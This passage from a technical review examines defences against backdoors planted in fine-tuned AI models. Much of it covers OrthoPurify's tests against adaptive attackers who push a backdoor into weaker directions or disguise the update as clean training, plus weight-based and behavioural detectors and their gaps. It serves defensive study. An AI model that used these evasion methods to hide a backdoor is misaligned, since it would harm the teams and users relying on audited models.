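| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.94 (no pressure) | 100% | 0% | 123.1 | 126.1 | 7 |
| 3.68 | 100% | 0% | 127.3 | 127.4 | 7 |
| 2.07 | 100% | 7.6% | 129.5 | 123.6 | 16 |
| 1.47 | 99.4% | 0% | 123.6 | 116.9 | 16 |
| 1.51 | 99.8% | 0% | 129.9 | 120.5 | 16 |
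| 1.46 | 99.8% | 0% | 131.3 | 118.5 | 17 |

The pressure reduced the largest singular value in the projector's second layer by 63%, which means that the layer's strongest direction had 86% less energy. The backdoor still worked at least 99% of the time, and the captions were as good as before.

But OrthoPurify still reduced attack success to 0% in four of the five models trained under pressure to move the backdoor out of the ten strongest directions, and to 7.6% in the other. Its deletion leaves the tail unchanged, so the tail and the rest of the head were not enough to keep the backdoor working, which still depended on something in those ten directions.

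The last column shows that the number of flagged directions rose from 7 to 17, although OrthoPurify compares only ten per matrix. The count therefore probably covers both matrices of the projector, which would make the maximum 20. If so, OrthoPurify deleted nearly every direction it inspected in the model trained at the highest pressure. This still removed the backdoor, but it lowered the caption score by 12.8 points, whereas deletion had slightly raised the score of the model trained without pressure.

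Deleting 17 of 20 directions is also weaker evidence about where the backdoor lay, because it could stop the backdoor indirectly. In the earlier control experiments, deleting directions that served the ordinary task also stopped two of the six backdoors. A useful control would remove the same amount of energy from the tail and measure attack success again, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

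### Are the backdoor and the task entangled?

Yang and colleagues argue that the attacker fails because training entangles the backdoor with the task. The pressure therefore acts on all the strong directions alike and can't be limited to the ones the backdoor uses. As a result, the update keeps its relative structure, and the backdoor stays in the ten strongest directions.

Their earlier finding that the flagged directions mostly can't sustain a backdoor alone supports part of this. Uniform pressure also might not help the attacker for a simpler reason, which is that OrthoPurify selects directions by rank, and shrinking them all by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. If singular values of 10, 3 and 1 become 5, 1.5 and 0.5, the first direction still ranks first.

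The claim that the relative structure survives fits the data less well. The angles OrthoPurify measures depend on where the ten strongest directions point, not on how strong they are. If the pressure had only shrunk these directions, OrthoPurify would have flagged the same seven each time. The number flagged more than doubled, so the ten strongest directions must have changed.

One possible reason is that the pressure brought the singular values closer together. When the tenth and eleventh directions are almost equally strong, small chance differences in training determine which one ranks in the top ten, and some of the directions that newly enter may be harmless ones that the clean copy lacks. A clean model trained under the same pressure would show how many flags come from the pressure alone. Yang and colleagues did not include one, so the rise from 7 to 17 isn't evidence that the backdoor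 spread over more directions.

The paper also reports only the largest singular value of one layer. The total energy and its split between head and tail could have changed in several ways consistent with that value, so it is unclear how much the pressure enlarged the tail, although the attack was meant to increase the tail's role.

The experiment covers one trigger in one model, with one strategy and one reported result at each level of pressure. The trigger was visual, and the attacker changed only the projector, which has two matrices. A language model has hundreds, and its behaviour may be split differently between head and tail. The experiment shows that one reasonable attempt to use the tail failed. This is useful because nobody else seems to have published such an attempt, but it is far from showing that the tail is unusable.

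### A backdoor that resembles clean training

The second attacker left the backdoor among the strongest directions and tried to make the whole update look like the result of clean training. An audit of the top ten directions would have covered this backdoor, so the test is whether the defender recognises it.

Yang and colleagues trained seven backdoored models with increasing pressure to resemble clean models. In the two under the most pressure, the backdoor failed even with no defence (success rates of 5.5% and 0%). It worked in the other five, and the table shows how OrthoPurify affected them at three thresholds. A lower threshold is stricter because the defence also deletes directions that differ less from the clean ones.

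| Threshold | Attack success in the five models | Average caption score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 94% to 99% | 122.2 |
| 50° (the default) | 91% to 96% | 121.4 |
| 30° | 1% to 25% | 120.4 |
| 20° | 0% | 118.8 |

OrthoPurify had removed every ordinary backdoor, but at its default setting it was almost useless against this attacker. At 20°, it removed all five backdoors.

A defender would have trouble noticing the failure at 50° because the captions looked normal and attack success can't be measured without knowing the trigger. Yang and colleagues advise anyone who suspects an adaptive attacker to lower the threshold while watching performance on clean examples. Following that advice limits the damage to the model, but the defender still doesn't know when the threshold is low enough.

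The stricter limit of 20° probably also catches some directions that belong to the task, because in ordinary backdoored models most of the five strongest directions were within 30° of the clean ones. The caption score fell by 3.4 points on average and by 6 to 8.5 in three of the five models, though Yang and colleagues describe the captions as comparable to those of the undefended models. They tested clean models only at 50°, where one of the four already lost some accuracy. The effect of a 20° limit on clean models is therefore unknown, and it matters because most updates that a platform receives are presumably clean.

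The attacker in this test seems to have known the clean reference that OrthoPurify used. A real attacker would not have that advantage if the defender kept the reference private.

Yang and colleagues found a sharp trade-off for the attacker. The backdoor worked 94% of the time at one level of pressure and only 5.5% of the time at the next. They conclude that the trade-off is unavoidable because a backdoor needs directions that differ from those of the ordinary task, but testing a single trigger and a single way of applying the pressure is not enough to show this.

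Two simpler attackers failed even at the default threshold. One had only a noisy copy of the projector's original weights, and the other tried to evade detection by planting a backdoor with three alternative outputs. Both backdoors worked almost every time before the deletion and never afterwards.

### Detectors without an adaptive test

Most of the other detectors have not been tested against this kind of attacker. Bulut says the results don't apply to an attacker who knows how the page of evidence works, and wants that case studied before anyone uses the method in practice. In their main experiments, Zhong and Raghunathan tested their monitor on backdoored models that other groups had published before it existed and on models they trained themselves with standard recipes, so none of the models was built to evade it.

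In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, the later version of their study of adapters, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) also assume an attacker who ignores the detector. They call robustness against adaptive attackers an open problem and expect that hiding would make a backdoor somewhat less effective. OrthoPurify's first test is a reason not to rely on this, because the backdoor worked as well under pressure to hide as without it. That test used an image model's projector, and adapters for language models may behave differently.

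For language models, Petrowitsch and colleagues found that some variants of their backdoors evaded detection methods that inspect weights, while others evaded those that inspect activations and outputs. No single method detected both kinds of variant.

### Inspecting more directions

If an attacker knows k, the defender's obvious response is to raise k. For OrthoPurify, Yang and colleagues recommend starting with ten directions per matrix and keeping the largest number that doesn't harm performance on clean examples.

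A larger k helps less if the attacker has made the update flatter. Suppose the 20 strongest of 1,000 directions hold 40% of the energy. In the extreme case where all 1,000 became equally strong, any 20 would hold 2%, and the auditor would have to examine 400 to cover the original 40%. The drawbacks described earlier also grow with k, because a monitor needs more calibration data and the lists of decoded words include more unrelated ones.

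An alternative is to examine every direction above a chosen strength. The remaining tail can then add at most σₖ₊₁|a| to a matrix's output, however the attacker trained the model. Choosing a safe strength is still difficult, because small changes add up across layers.

### Running only the inspected part

Truncation is more thorough than detection because it discards everything in the tail, regardless of what the attacker knew. No detector can guarantee the same, because it has to recognise the backdoor.

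Truncating the update removes any legitimate learning in the tail, which ranges from almost nothing to a large part of the new skill, depending on how the supplier trained the model. The team also has to repeat its performance tests, because nobody has used the truncated model before.

Truncation gives no protection against a backdoor in the head. A team that truncates an update has fewer directions to judge, but it still has to judge them correctly. In OrthoPurify's second test, the defence inspected the directions that contained the backdoor, but at the default threshold the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. None of these studies tested truncation against an attacker who expected it.

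### Comparing with clean fine-tunes

A clean reference helps with that judgement because it shows what the same kind of training does without an attacker. It can also be quick to produce. OrthoPurify's whole procedure, including training its clean copy, took 46 seconds on one graphics card. In the same comparison, further training the suspect model on clean data took 25 minutes and left the backdoor in place.

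But the reference has to resemble the supplier's training. Yang and colleagues repeated the procedure with three less suitable sets of clean data: photographs from another collection, much shorter captions, and questions instead of captions. With each set, the success rate of two ordinary attacks still fell to 0%. But after the defence removed BadNet, the caption score was 111.8 with the other photographs, compared with 125.9 with suitable data. A poorly matched reference makes ordinary directions look unusual, so the defence deletes them. The problem would probably be worse at the strict threshold needed against an adaptive attacker, but Yang and colleagues did not test a poorly matched reference at that threshold.

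Bulut used more references, with 30 clean fine-tunes for one table of the page and 22 for the other. These were trained on the same kind of tasks and with the same settings as the updates under review. A real buyer may not know those tasks or settings. Bulut trained and checked 1,520 models in 38.5 hours on one workstation, or about a minute and a half each, so 30 references would take roughly 45 minutes. But those models have 270 million parameters each, and a model with 7 billion would need much more computing.

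### Adding behavioural checks

Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend running methods from both families, and Bulut's results show the benefit against ordinary attackers. Of the 47 backdoored models with full fine-tuning, the reader caught 39 with either page alone, seven only with the outputs page and one only with the weights page. Investigating every model flagged by either check would have caught all 47. If the false alarm rates added up, the two checks together would flag just under 3% of clean models. The weights page caught none of the backdoored LoRA adapters, so adding it to the outputs page would not have helped there.

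The extra check in Bulut's study took little compute, only one pass through each of the two models for each of six example tasks. However, it requires running an untrusted model, which an audit of the weights alone avoids.

Other behavioural checks take more work. Lelle tested adapters with a set of probe prompts and notes that the work grows in proportion to the number of probes. The set must also include a prompt close to the unknown trigger, and the test only labels an adapter suspect or clean, without showing what it learned. Lelle therefore treats weight checks as a complement to behavioural ones.

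Defences that act on each request slow the model for as long as it is in use. Yang and colleagues compared OrthoPurify with two such defences for image models, PurMM and CleanSight. PurMM more than tripled the response time, from 1.5 to 4.7 seconds, and CleanSight increased it by half. Both stopped the BadNet attack completely. TrojVLM, which inserts the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal caption, still succeeded 50% of the time against PurMM and 12% against CleanSight.

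Combining checks should make evasion harder, because the attacker has to satisfy several at once, but how much harder is unknown. Bulut did not test the checks on either page against an adaptive attacker. If an attacker knows both checks, their misses may not be independent, so multiplying their miss rates is not a reliable way to estimate the remaining risk.

### Why no detector can be complete

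Petrowitsch and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that an attacker can in principle make a backdoor undetectable, and they conclude that no detector can catch every backdoor, however well engineered. Researchers can therefore only compare detectors on a given class of backdoors.

This result doesn't imply that an ordinary supplier could easily plant such a backdoor through fine-tuning. The attackers who tried to evade OrthoPurify also failed, although stopping one of them took a stricter threshold. But a team should treat a clean audit as evidence, at best, that the kinds of backdoor the method has been tested on are unlikely to be present. For most weight-based detectors, those tests don't yet include any backdoors from an adaptive attacker. A team that can't accept the remaining risk has to reduce it another way, for example by doing the fine-tuning itself on data it has checked.
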